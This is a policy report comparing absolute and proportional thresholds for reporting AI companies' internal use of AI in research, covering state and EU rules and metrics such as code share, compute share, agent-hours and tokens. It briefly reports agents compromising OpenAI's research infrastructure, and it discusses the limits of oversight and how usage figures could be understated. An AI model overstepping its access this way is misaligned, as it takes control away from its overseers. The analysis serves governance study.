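# Absolute versus proportional thresholds for reporting AI companies' internal use of AI

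## What a usage threshold is and where it would apply

A usage threshold is the level of internal AI use at which an AI company must start reporting to a government or report more. A proportional threshold sets that level as a share or ratio, such as AI writing half of the new code in the company's software. An absolute threshold sets it as an amount, such as one million hours of work by AI systems in a month, whatever the company's size. A company can reach one kind of threshold without reaching the other. No American state law on advanced AI has either kind yet, and neither does the European Union's code of practice.

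### Internal use and why governments want to know about it

Internal use is a developer's use of AI systems inside its own organisation, including systems it has not released. AI R&D automation is a narrower term for using AI systems to do parts of the work of developing and improving AI. A lab's lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a contract is making internal use of AI but not automating AI R&D, while an engineer who has the same system fix a bug in the lab's training software is doing both.

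*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from government, academia, civil society and frontier companies (those that build the most advanced models). It divides AI research into engineering tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, and scientific tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run. At the time, AI systems were providing most of their value in engineering. One company employee described using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice settings for training later models), far more than he could have built alone.

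Toner and colleagues define automation as any use of AI that accelerates AI research. A usage threshold can only count activity, such as code written, hours run or computing power used, and more activity doesn't always mean faster research. The workshop report cites a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down, so a lab could cross a usage threshold without speeding up its research much. Usage filings are therefore useful evidence about acceleration, but not enough to establish it without other evidence.

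Governments care about internal use partly because it happens before release. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. They give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it publicly. A regulator who waits for a release may not learn about such a model until it has already helped to build its successor.

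Toner and colleagues describe two further risks, both specific to automated research. As AI systems take over more of the work, human researchers understand less of it and have less time to check it. If research speeds up, everyone else has less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. At the extreme, a company's research could accelerate greatly in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

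Experts disagree about how likely that is. Some workshop participants expected AI research to become very highly automated quickly, while others expected an early plateau. According to the report, new data may not settle the matter because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. There is still a case for reporting despite this disagreement, since outsiders now depend on whatever companies choose to publish. However, participants with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally, and a strict legal duty to report could put lawyers in charge of those conversations.

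### Units, and three things that "threshold" can mean

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A company may run thousands of copies of one system, called instances, at once. An agent-hour is one instance running for one hour, and an agent-workday is eight agent-hours. So 500 instances that each run for eight hours produce 4,000 agent-hours, or 500 agent-workdays.

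A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that developers use to count what a language model reads and writes. Compute is computing work or capacity, measured in operations (FLOP), chip-hours or money. A proportional threshold, unlike an absolute one, also needs a denominator, the total against which the company measures the share, such as all the code it merged into its software that month or all the compute it used.

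Discussions of reporting laws often run together three separate parts of a statute. Here is each with a made-up clause:

- The coverage test decides which companies the law applies to at all. "This law applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations."
- The usage trigger is the level of internal use at which a covered company must report, or report more. "A covered company must file once its agents run for one million agent-hours in a month."
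- The reported measure is the figure in the filing. "The filing must state the share of the company's compute that its agents used."

The trigger and the reported measure in these examples use different units. A real law could likewise impose the reporting duty once use reaches an absolute amount and then require the company to report a proportion, or the reverse.

Keeping the parts separate also makes it easier to see which one an objection concerns. If critics say reporting would burden small labs, a legislature can raise the coverage test without changing the trigger. If they say a company could cross the line without knowing it, the problem is probably the trigger, because internal use changes from week to week, while a training run or a year's revenue is a matter of record.

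### What present law requires

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial copy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both follow it closely. The European counterpart is the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

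| Regime | Coverage test | Main duties on internal use | Usage trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer: a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also more than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included | Large developers publish a framework that covers internal-use risk, and send the state a summary of any internal-use risk assessment every three months | None |
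| New York, RAISE Act | Same two tests | Same two duties | None |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two tests | Same two duties; the framework duty and an annual outside audit begin in January 2028 | None |
| EU, Code of Practice | Models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, with a presumption above 10^25 operations | A report on each model that describes its use in developing other models, with updates after material changes in use | None |

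None of the four contains a usage trigger. Their numerical tests for coverage all use absolute thresholds, set in training compute and, in the American states, also in revenue.

The state tests have two steps. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Both internal-use duties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, and the states' incident forms include a field for whether the incident arose from internal use.

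Large developers send the state a summary of risk. None of the three statutes prescribes a figure for agent-hours, tokens or the share of code that AI wrote. The summary is due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule, which in New York requires the regulator's agreement. A developer that runs ten agents and one that runs ten thousand therefore follow the same timetable. Maheshwari and colleagues describe California, New York and the EU as requiring "internal use risk reports". This is somewhat stronger than the state texts, which require developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

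The summaries are also confidential. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and had developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. If a state later added usage figures to these filings, they would probably be confidential too.

One phrase in the state laws comes close to a usage trigger. A developer's published framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". The statutes do not define "extensively", so each developer decides what counts as extensive use, and reaching that level requires an internal review but no filing. The separate duty to publish a transparency report applies only when a developer deploys a model. All three laws define "deploy" as making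 the model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger that duty.

A general argument supports leaving such words imprecise. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A number for "extensive" use written in 2025 might well be outdated by now. But without a number, regulators can't compare how two companies interpret the word.

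New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, which large developers must renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Both statutes require names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither mentions usage figures, but under each the statement must also contain all the information the regulator requires, which may allow the regulator to ask for usage figures without a new law.

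The European code requires developers to disclose more. Before placing a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report describes how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It also covers the techniques, including the use of other AI systems, that the developer intends to use to improve the model over the next six months. These requirements directly address AI R&D automation, though a description in words satisfies them.

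Two other parts of the AI Office's code resemble usage triggers. Developers must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and the code lists a material change in the model's use as one example. They must also choose "trigger points" for extra testing, which they may define by inference compute (the compute used to run a model rather than train it) or by the number of people with access. A trigger point defined in either way is effectively a usage threshold, but the developer chooses it, and reaching it leads to a light evaluation of the model, with no report to the regulator.

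Under the code, the Model Report is due when a model goes to market, which can be months after the company starts using it internally. Toner and colleagues point out that the AI Act may not apply at all to internal use outside the EU. In January 2026, they judged that SB 53 and the code do little overall to make indicators of AI R&D automation visible. The New York and Illinois texts copy California's internal-use duties almost word for word, so they give no reason to revise that judgement.

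Coverage tests can also drift from their intended scope. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would bind about 5 to 15 companies. When it was published, they warned that the 10^25 presumption might soon take in hundreds of models, and urged the European Commission to update it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model and developer. It must weigh whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria apply to coverage tests, but they are also a reasonable standard for a usage trigger. That standard would be hard to meet because agent-hours are recorded mainly in a company's own logs, whereas outsiders can estimate the size of a training run and revenue appears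 in accounts.

Much of this is new. SB 53 is a little over a year old, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting it into practice, lists which companies to cover among the design choices still to be made. The report also names the full automation of AI research as a challenge California has yet to respond to. New York starts enforcing its law in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), and the Illinois law takes effect the same month. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have together created a de facto national standard.

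As of December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the federal proposals on frontier AI. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained, according to the Daily Herald, that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. California and New York would let a developer follow a designated future federal standard in place of their own rules on incident reports, but not in place of the internal-use summaries. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for more of its Act, but only if the substitute also required independent audits.

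### Two designs for a rule that does not exist yet

Proportional and absolute thresholds are therefore design options for a future law. This report uses figures such as 50% of code, three agent-hours per human hour or one million agent-hours a month to illustrate how each design behaves. None of the four regimes uses these figures.

The choice between an absolute and a proportional threshold can determine whether a lab has to report. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers who each work 160 hours a month, for a total of 32,000 human hours. It also runs 400 instances day and night for 30 days, which makes 400 × 24 × 30 = 288,000 agent-hours. The ratio of agent-hours to human hours is nine to one, three times the illustrative proportional threshold, so the lab would have to report under that rule. It would not have to report under the absolute rule, because its total agent-hours are less than a third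 of the illustrative absolute threshold.

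## Thresholds set as a share of code, compute or labour

Small changes in how a proportional threshold defines its numerator or denominator can determine whether a lab has to report. The lab described earlier has nine agent-hours for every human hour. If its agents spend four-fifths of their session time waiting for instructions, and the rule counts only active time, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the lab does not have to report under a three-to-one threshold.

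AI companies and researchers have published or proposed four main fractions of this kind.

| Measure | Numerator | Possible denominators | Where the records sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Lines or merged changes that AI wrote | New code in the research repositories; new code in the whole company; code still in place some months later | Version-control systems, coding-tool logs |
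| Share of compute used by internal agents | Operations, chip-hours or dollars that internal agents consume | All company compute; R&D compute; compute for running models | Cluster schedulers, cloud bills |
| Agent time against human time | Agent-hours | Hours worked by researchers, by the research organisation or by all staff | Agent logs, personnel records |
| Share of tasks led by AI | Tasks that AI mostly completes by itself | All tasks on a list of AI R&D work, counted equally or weighted | Internal documents, plus someone's judgement of each task |

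The company holds nearly all of these records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that proposes fourteen metrics, warns that outsiders may struggle to verify such figures. It adds that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A reporting threshold based on usage would strengthen the incentive to understate, since a company just below it would not have to file a report.

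### Share of code written by AI

An AI company can easily count the lines of code it merged in a month, because its version-control system records each change and who submitted it. These systems do not reliably record whether a person or a model wrote the lines. The company has to infer that from labels that coding tools attach to their output, or by matching the tools' logs to the merged text. Someone also has to decide how to classify mixed work, such as a function that a model wrote and an engineer half rewrote.

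*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that as of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote 50% of new code at Google, citing parent company Alphabet's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025.

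These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the two companies because they are most of a year apart and Google's covers the whole company. It includes the code behind search, maps and every other product, most of which has little to do with building AI models. The share inside Google's AI lab could be higher or lower. Google's figure would also exactly equal a threshold of 50% of code, so its duty to report would depend on whether the statute said "at least half" or "more than half".

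A lab can easily change the share of its code that AI writes without changing its research. Suppose its engineers write 10,000 lines in a month and its agents write 40,000, so the AI share is 80%. If the agents also generate 50,000 lines of boilerplate (repetitive template code, such as configuration files and standard test scaffolding), the share rises to 90% even though the research hasn't advanced. Having an agent rename a function throughout a large codebase has a similar effect, because the version-control system logs every altered line as a change. A lab can also lower the share by keeping its agents' experiment scripts out of the main codebase, because a count of merged code misses them.

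A legislature could try to improve a measure based on lines of code. It could exclude automatically generated files, but the company's engineers would decide which files those are. It could count merged changes instead of lines, but that would reward a company for bundling its agents' work into fewer, larger changes. Counting only code that survives for three months would filter out much of the junk, but the regulator would get the figures three months late.

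Even an honest count of AI-written code is weak evidence about the speed of research. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, is that engineers whose tools write 90% of their code are less than twice as productive as before, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses a model that gives a reason to expect such a limit. Suppose researchers split their time equally between coding and other work, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. If code became instant and free, they could at most move all their time to the other work, which would double their useful output, while AI's share of the code would be close to 100%. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and real projects are more flexible than this, but the arithmetic shows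 how a very high code share can accompany a modest acceleration.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use agents, describes the amount of code as easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

### Share of compute used by internal agents

An agent uses compute whenever it reads or writes a token, so a lab's computing records reflect its activity even if nobody labels the output. Chan and colleagues' Metric 12, the distribution of compute usage, would have companies break down their compute by purpose: the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models inside the company, including as coding and research agents) and service to customers. A shift towards internal inference could suggest more automation, especially if internal inference grows faster than the compute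 used to serve customers.

Internal agents' share of compute depends heavily on which total it is measured against. A hypothetical lab might devote 10 units of compute to internal agents, 50 to training and experiments, and 40 to customers. The table shows how the agents' share changes if either of the other two uses doubles.

| Situation | Agents' share of all compute | Agents' share of R&D compute | Agents' share of inference |
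|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Training and experiments double | 6.7% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Customer use doubles | 7.1% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The agents do the same work in every row. A lab could fall below a threshold set as a share of all its compute by starting a training run it had already planned, and during rapid growth the share can fall even while the agents use more compute. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal with external inference, which could help to separate automation from company growth. In the example, training doesn't affect this comparison, but the popularity of the lab's products does. If a lab had no customers, its internal share would be 100% as soon as it ran one agent. The GovAI paper acknowledges that market conditions and investors' demands may strongly affect the split.

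The total used to calculate a share can change, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, fell sharply. If the researchers' coding agents ran as much as before in those weeks, this safety measure raised their share of the compute in use.

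In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and over the following week their allocation of chips for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so the total barely changed. A monthly share of compute could show the initial restriction as a jump in automation and not show the following week's shift at all. Dividing by the compute a company owns, rather than the compute in use, would steady the figure, but a delivery of new chips would then lower it.

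A compute share also depends on what counts as an agent's compute. Metric 12 puts internal inference and experiments in separate categories. If an agent launches a training experiment on a thousand chips, the agent's own tokens count as inference and the chips count as experimentation, even if no person approved the run. An agent that generates few tokens but directs a lot of hardware would therefore appear to use little compute. A statute could assign such runs to the agent, but the company would then have to record who or what started each job.

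Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Frontier companies probably already track compute closely, to manage costs and to reserve hardware months before a large training run. The main difficulty is sorting jobs into categories, and they suggest using automatic classifiers, one for jobs on the computing cluster and another for agents' logs. Companies organise research differently, so their categories may not match. A lab may also become more efficient and need less compute for the same activity, which complicates the metric. Outsiders can make rough estimates from what companies spend, but not at this level of detail.

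The authors rate the commercial sensitivity as high because the data would reveal a company's resources and research productivity to competitors. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, with the data potentially published as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates would work for tracking the industry, but the regulator needs each company's own figure to determine whether that company's duty has been triggered.

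Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute as one of its three measurements. The snapshot covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and shows how compute was divided between AI R&D and safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This division is different from the share of compute used by agents.

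Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute doesn't directly represent the effort involved. Similarly, coding agents could write nearly all of a lab's code while using a small part of its compute, if training uses enough of it. A 50% threshold might then be too low for code but unreachable for compute at the same lab.

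#### Capital share of R&D spending

GovAI's Metric 13 uses money. It is the percentage of a company's AI R&D spending that goes on compute:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending, including labour, compute and other costs) × 100

As AI systems take over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly feasible and moderately sensitive. Companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes, tax law supplies standard definitions of R&D, and separating compute from labour is ordinary accounting. Of the measures here, this is the closest to what outside auditors already know how to check.

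The capital share is also the measure least specific to agents, because a lab that trains large models can have a high share without using any agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may rise because of larger training runs, changes in the price of compute or waste, and propose reading it together with the compute breakdown.

A hypothetical lab spends $800 million on R&D, of which $200 million goes to staff and other costs and $600 million to compute, including $100 million for its agents. Its capital share, meaning compute as a share of R&D spending, is 75%, and its agents' share is 12.5%. The next year it spends another $400 million on compute for training and changes nothing else. Its capital share rises to 83.3%, and its agents' share falls to 8.3%. The lab could therefore have to start reporting under a threshold on capital share, or be allowed to stop under a threshold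 on the agents' share, even though its use of agents had not changed.

### Agent time against human time

As of mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, which is roughly one agent running around the clock for every person at work. By November the ratio had reached 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, published on 18 November. This is 45.6 agent-hours per human day, or nearly two agents running around the clock for every person.

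Before June 2026, total agent runtime in OpenAI's research organisation was still below total human labour. By this measure, a rule that applies when agent runtime reaches three times human labour would have begun to cover OpenAI between June and the middle of August.

The ratio compares durations, but an hour of agent time does not correspond to a fixed amount of human working time. eWeek points out that the count adds up many agents running at once, including subagents that other agents started, so a ratio of 3.1 does not mean that one AI did three days' research in a day. Ten agents that try the same fix in parallel for an hour add ten agent-hours to the count, even if nine of the attempts are discarded.

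Idle time matters more. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a lab's agents were idle that often, a ratio of 3.1 agent-hours to human hours based on open sessions would fall to 0.62 when only active hours were counted. The ratio could therefore differ fivefold under a statute that does not define a running agent. Speed is also a problem, because active agent-hours fall by half if new chips let the same model finish the same tasks in half the time.

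OpenAI defines a human "researcher" broadly, as any member of its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. If a research organisation of 1,000 people has 3,100 agent-workdays for each day they work, the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays is 3.1. Leaving out 300 managers and support staff would raise it to 4.4.

Salaried researchers rarely record their hours, so the ratio of agent-hours to human hours depends on an assumed workday. With 24.8 agent-hours per person, the ratio is 3.1 if people work the official eight hours, but 2.5 if they actually work ten, which is under the three-to-one threshold. A company-wide ratio would differ again, since OpenAI reports that agent use has grown faster in its research organisation than in its other teams.

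OpenAI's metrics cover most, but not all, of its use of coding agents, because the tools keep changing, so the true ratio is probably somewhat higher. Incomplete coverage also means that a company can report an increase just by logging another tool.

Use also varies widely between people. In mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A small group of heavy users can therefore push an organisation above a threshold based on its total use.

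Spending is an alternative measure here too, and OpenAI's second post compares agent usage with the cost of human labour. A spending ratio handles idle sessions fairly well, since a waiting agent produces no tokens. But the ratio depends on prices, so if OpenAI halved what it charges for a model, the same work would count for half as much.

### Why a share flattens while a ratio keeps rising

A lab can report the same hours as a ratio or as a share, and the two behave very differently once agents do most of the running. Let *A* be agent-hours and *H* human hours. The ratio is *r* = *A*/*H*. The agents' share of all hours is *A*/(*A* + *H*), and dividing the top and bottom by *H* gives:

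agent share = *r*/(1 + *r*)

OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 in August converts to a share of 75.6% (3.1/4.1), and its ratio of 5.7 in November converts to 85.1% (5.7/6.7). The ratio rose by 84% in about three months, while the share rose by less than ten percentage points.

| Agent-hours per human hour | Agents' share of hours | Humans' share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 3.1 | 75.6% | 24.4% |
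| 5.7 | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 19 | 95% | 5% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

Agents' share of total labour cannot exceed 100%, because each additional agent-hour increases both the numerator and the denominator. Going from one agent-hour per human hour to two raises the share by 16.7 percentage points, but going from nine to ten raises it by only 0.9. The ratio of agent-hours to human hours has no such limit, because its denominator contains only human hours and a company can keep adding agents as long as it has the compute to run them.

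A threshold of three agent-hours per human hour is equivalent to a threshold of 75% of all hours, so both apply to the same labs on the same day. The choice between a ratio and a share does affect the figures companies file afterwards and how much an error in them matters. Two labs that report shares of 98% and 99% look almost identical, yet the first has 49 agent-hours per human hour and the second has 99. An error of one percentage point, which is easy to make with incomplete logs, could hide a doubling of the ratio. If a legislature wants higher tiers of duty above the first threshold, it can set the tiers at 3, 10 and 30 to one. Written as shares, these would be 75%, 90.9% and 96.8%, and the upper tiers would be hard to tell apart.

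The share of code written by AI also has a ceiling of 100%, which hides large differences between companies near the top. "More than 90%" describes both a company whose AI writes ten lines for each human line and one whose AI writes two hundred. Reporting lines of AI code per line of human code would remove the ceiling, though the count would still include boilerplate.

A ratio of AI work to human hours is undefined when no human hours remain, because the denominator is zero, while AI's share of the work is 100%. The ratio also rises when a company dismisses staff and runs the same agents as before. For example, cutting human hours by a quarter raises a ratio of 3.1 to 4.1.

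Chan and colleagues suggest that the last few percentage points, where the measure flattens, are important. Most tasks in AI research could be automated while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limits progress. Automating that activity could greatly speed up research but barely change the metrics. Pistillo and colleagues go further and regard existing measures of this kind as already saturated or soon to be.

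### Share of tasks led by AI

A count of tasks avoids some of these problems because it depends on who is in charge of a task, not how much text or runtime the task produces. Anthropic's version uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents complete most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the result.

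In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any category that Anthropic measured. A 50% threshold would therefore have covered Anthropic if it counted all work at the "AI collaborates" level or above, but not if it counted only work that Claude led.

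According to IT之家, Anthropic built the index by sampling internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and identifying about 15,000 model development tasks in them. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

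Several of these steps could change the result even if the research stayed the same, including the division into categories. Suppose AI leads 20 of 100 categories, a share of 20%. If the company splits five of those 20 into three narrower ones each, AI leads 30 of 110, or 27%. The source material also affects the result, because written records capture a bug fix better than a conversation in which two researchers drop an idea. Anthropic's own model, Claude, does the grading, and a later version might grade the same tasks more generously or more strictly. A regulator would therefore want the company to have both versions grade some of the same tasks before comparing one year with the next.

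The share of tasks that AI leads depends on how the tasks are weighted. A simple count gives a trivial chore the same weight as the design of a training run. A statute could instead weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, but automation changes those hours. Suppose two tasks each take 50 human hours a week, then agents take over one and the researchers put all 100 hours into the other. AI now leads half of the tasks by simple count but none when they are weighted by current human hours, because nobody spends any time on the automated task. OpenAI expects a shift of this sort, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing part of researchers' effort. A statute could avoid the problem by fixing the weights at a base date, as statisticians do in some price indices.

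However, fixed weights become outdated. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless because having AI changes what work a company does. That seems too harsh for a measure that rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons over several years. If agents make it easy to run experiments that nobody bothered to run before, those experiments are listed as AI-led tasks even though AI has not taken over any work from people.

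Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI has also used Epoch AI's list of research tasks, but to classify what its agents' tokens go towards and how often the agents succeed, not to assign automation levels. It found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making companies report something similar to Anthropic's automation levels. Companies would need to use the same task list and weights before such a requirement could support a threshold.

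It would also need someone outside the company to check the grades. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators internal access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor metrics like these. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on how much compute the company devotes to safety was dropped midway through the project. Confidential filing would ease the worry about competitors, but it would not settle what the evidence means. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read all of it.

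## Thresholds set as agent-hours, tokens or instances

A company can't get under an absolute threshold by hiring more people or starting another training run. An absolute threshold also fits one worry about internal use better than a proportional one does, because people have to check what agents do, and the amount of checking grows with the number of agents, whatever fraction of the company's work they do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, and people review about 50 of them. With twice as many agents and the same reviewers, people would see half as large a fraction of the activity.

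The difficulty is deciding what to count. A legislature could choose among four units.

| Measure | What the company logs | What the law must define | How the count could fall without less work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | When each session opens and closes | Idle time, sub-agents, agents inside training runs | Close sessions while agents wait; use faster chips |
| Instances running at once | Sessions open at a given moment | Peak or average, length of the interval, sub-agents | Queue the work so that fewer agents run for longer |
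| Tokens | Text read and written in each request | Tokens read, written or both; cached tokens | Switch to a model that fits more text into each token |
| Spending at list prices | Tokens multiplied by each model's price | Discounts, the date of the prices, models with no price | Cut the list price; move work to a cheaper model |

### Agent-hours

Anthropic's published figures for August 2026 can give totals for the time all sessions were open that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

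Anthropic's measurements of AI development, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, put the number of agents doing research and engineering work at the company "at any one time" that month at approximately 30,000. If that figure includes nights and weekends, the total is 30,000 × 24 × 31 = 22.3 million agent-hours, over twenty times the illustrative threshold of one million a month. If it covers only working hours, at 160 a month, the total is 4.8 million.

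A second study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), points to a smaller number. It found that by August interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. The company had more than 3,500 employees in October, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article about the study. At 160 hours a month each, 3,500 people work 560,000 hours, which implies about 3.4 million interactive agent-hours a month. The Fortune article omits the word "interactive", but the word probably matters a great deal, because the count may exclude agents that run without a person in the session.

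Excluding idle time could bring the total below the threshold. Anthropic's sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for a person. If the 3.4 million hours include that waiting, only about 670,000 were active.

| What counts as an agent-hour | Rough total for Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30,000 agents, day and night | 22.3 million |
| 30,000 agents, working hours only | 4.8 million |
| Interactive sessions, waiting included | 3.4 million |
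| Interactive sessions, active time only | 0.67 million |

If a statute counted only active time in interactive sessions, a company with tens of thousands of agents could lawfully report fewer than one million agent-hours.

The number of agent-hours also depends on whether the count includes time agents spend waiting for machines. Suppose an agent starts a ten-hour experiment and reads the result when it ends. If the session stays open, this adds ten hours to the total. If the company's software closes the session and opens a new one when the experiment ends, the same work adds a few minutes. Counting only the time when a model is producing text would remove the incentive to close sessions this way, but it would also ignore the hours the experiment runs on the company's chips.

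A threshold set in agent-hours needs a rule for counting sub-agents. If an agent runs for an hour and starts ten sub-agents that run for half an hour each, the total is six agent-hours with the sub-agents included and one without them. A law that excluded sub-agents would leave most of the work in a large coordinated project uncounted.

Training complicates a count of agent-hours. Each practice attempt in reinforcement learning can be a separate agent session, so one training run could use more agent-hours than all the agents that help the research staff. These attempts don't do the lab's research, so a trigger for AI R&D automation should probably exclude them. The company would then have to label every session as training, testing or work, and mislabeling one large run could determine whether it had to file a report.

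### Instances running at once

The software that manages agents can count open sessions at any moment. A law should specify sessions, because engineers use "a running copy" of a model to mean one loaded into a server's memory. Each loaded copy can serve many agents at the same time, so a lab with 10,000 agents may have far fewer copies. A company that wanted a low count could defend reporting copies on technical grounds.

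The average number of instances running at once is the agent-hour total divided by the hours in the period. One million agent-hours in a 30-day month, for example, is an average of about 1,389 instances (1,000,000 ÷ 720). A peak count captures short bursts that an average smooths out.

Peak numbers of agents can vary widely from day to day, though. Goldman (2026) reported in June that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning and tens of thousands on some other days. One employee's busiest day could therefore take a company past a threshold of several thousand instances. By contrast, Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which used activity data from Claude Code, found that users were mostly running one or two agents at a time.

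The number of instances also depends on the length of the interval over which they are counted. Pistillo and colleagues' figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Running 30,000 agents for a week takes about five million agent-hours. If the two figures cover roughly the same agents, the average transcript represents three to six minutes of running time. Counting every agent active at some point during an hour, instead of at one instant, could then raise the total from 30,000 to 300,000 or more.

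OpenAI's figures on how many agents each researcher runs at once are daily peaks and include sub-agents. Adding up those peaks would overstate the company's peak, since researchers may be busiest at different times of day. To get a company-wide figure, a regulator would have to require a count across all users at the same moment.

### Tokens

The token count depends less than the other three counts on how the company defines an agent. The system that runs a model must process every token, and it can record the number for each request. An idle agent adds no tokens, and a sub-agent's tokens count like any others.

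But a token total can change enormously depending on the rule for counting text that an agent reads more than once. An agent usually works in steps, and at each step the model processes the instructions and everything that has happened so far. Developers reduce computation by caching, which means storing and reusing the results of processing earlier text.

An agent might start with 50,000 tokens of code and instructions, then perform 100 steps and write 500 tokens at each. For simplicity, we can assume that its tools return no text.

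- It writes 100 × 500 = 50,000 tokens.
- Its starting text and its own writing come to 100,000 tokens, if each token counts once.
- At the first step it reads 50,000 tokens, at the second 50,500, and so on up to 99,500 at the last. Together these come to 7,475,000, so the total for reading and writing is 7,525,000.

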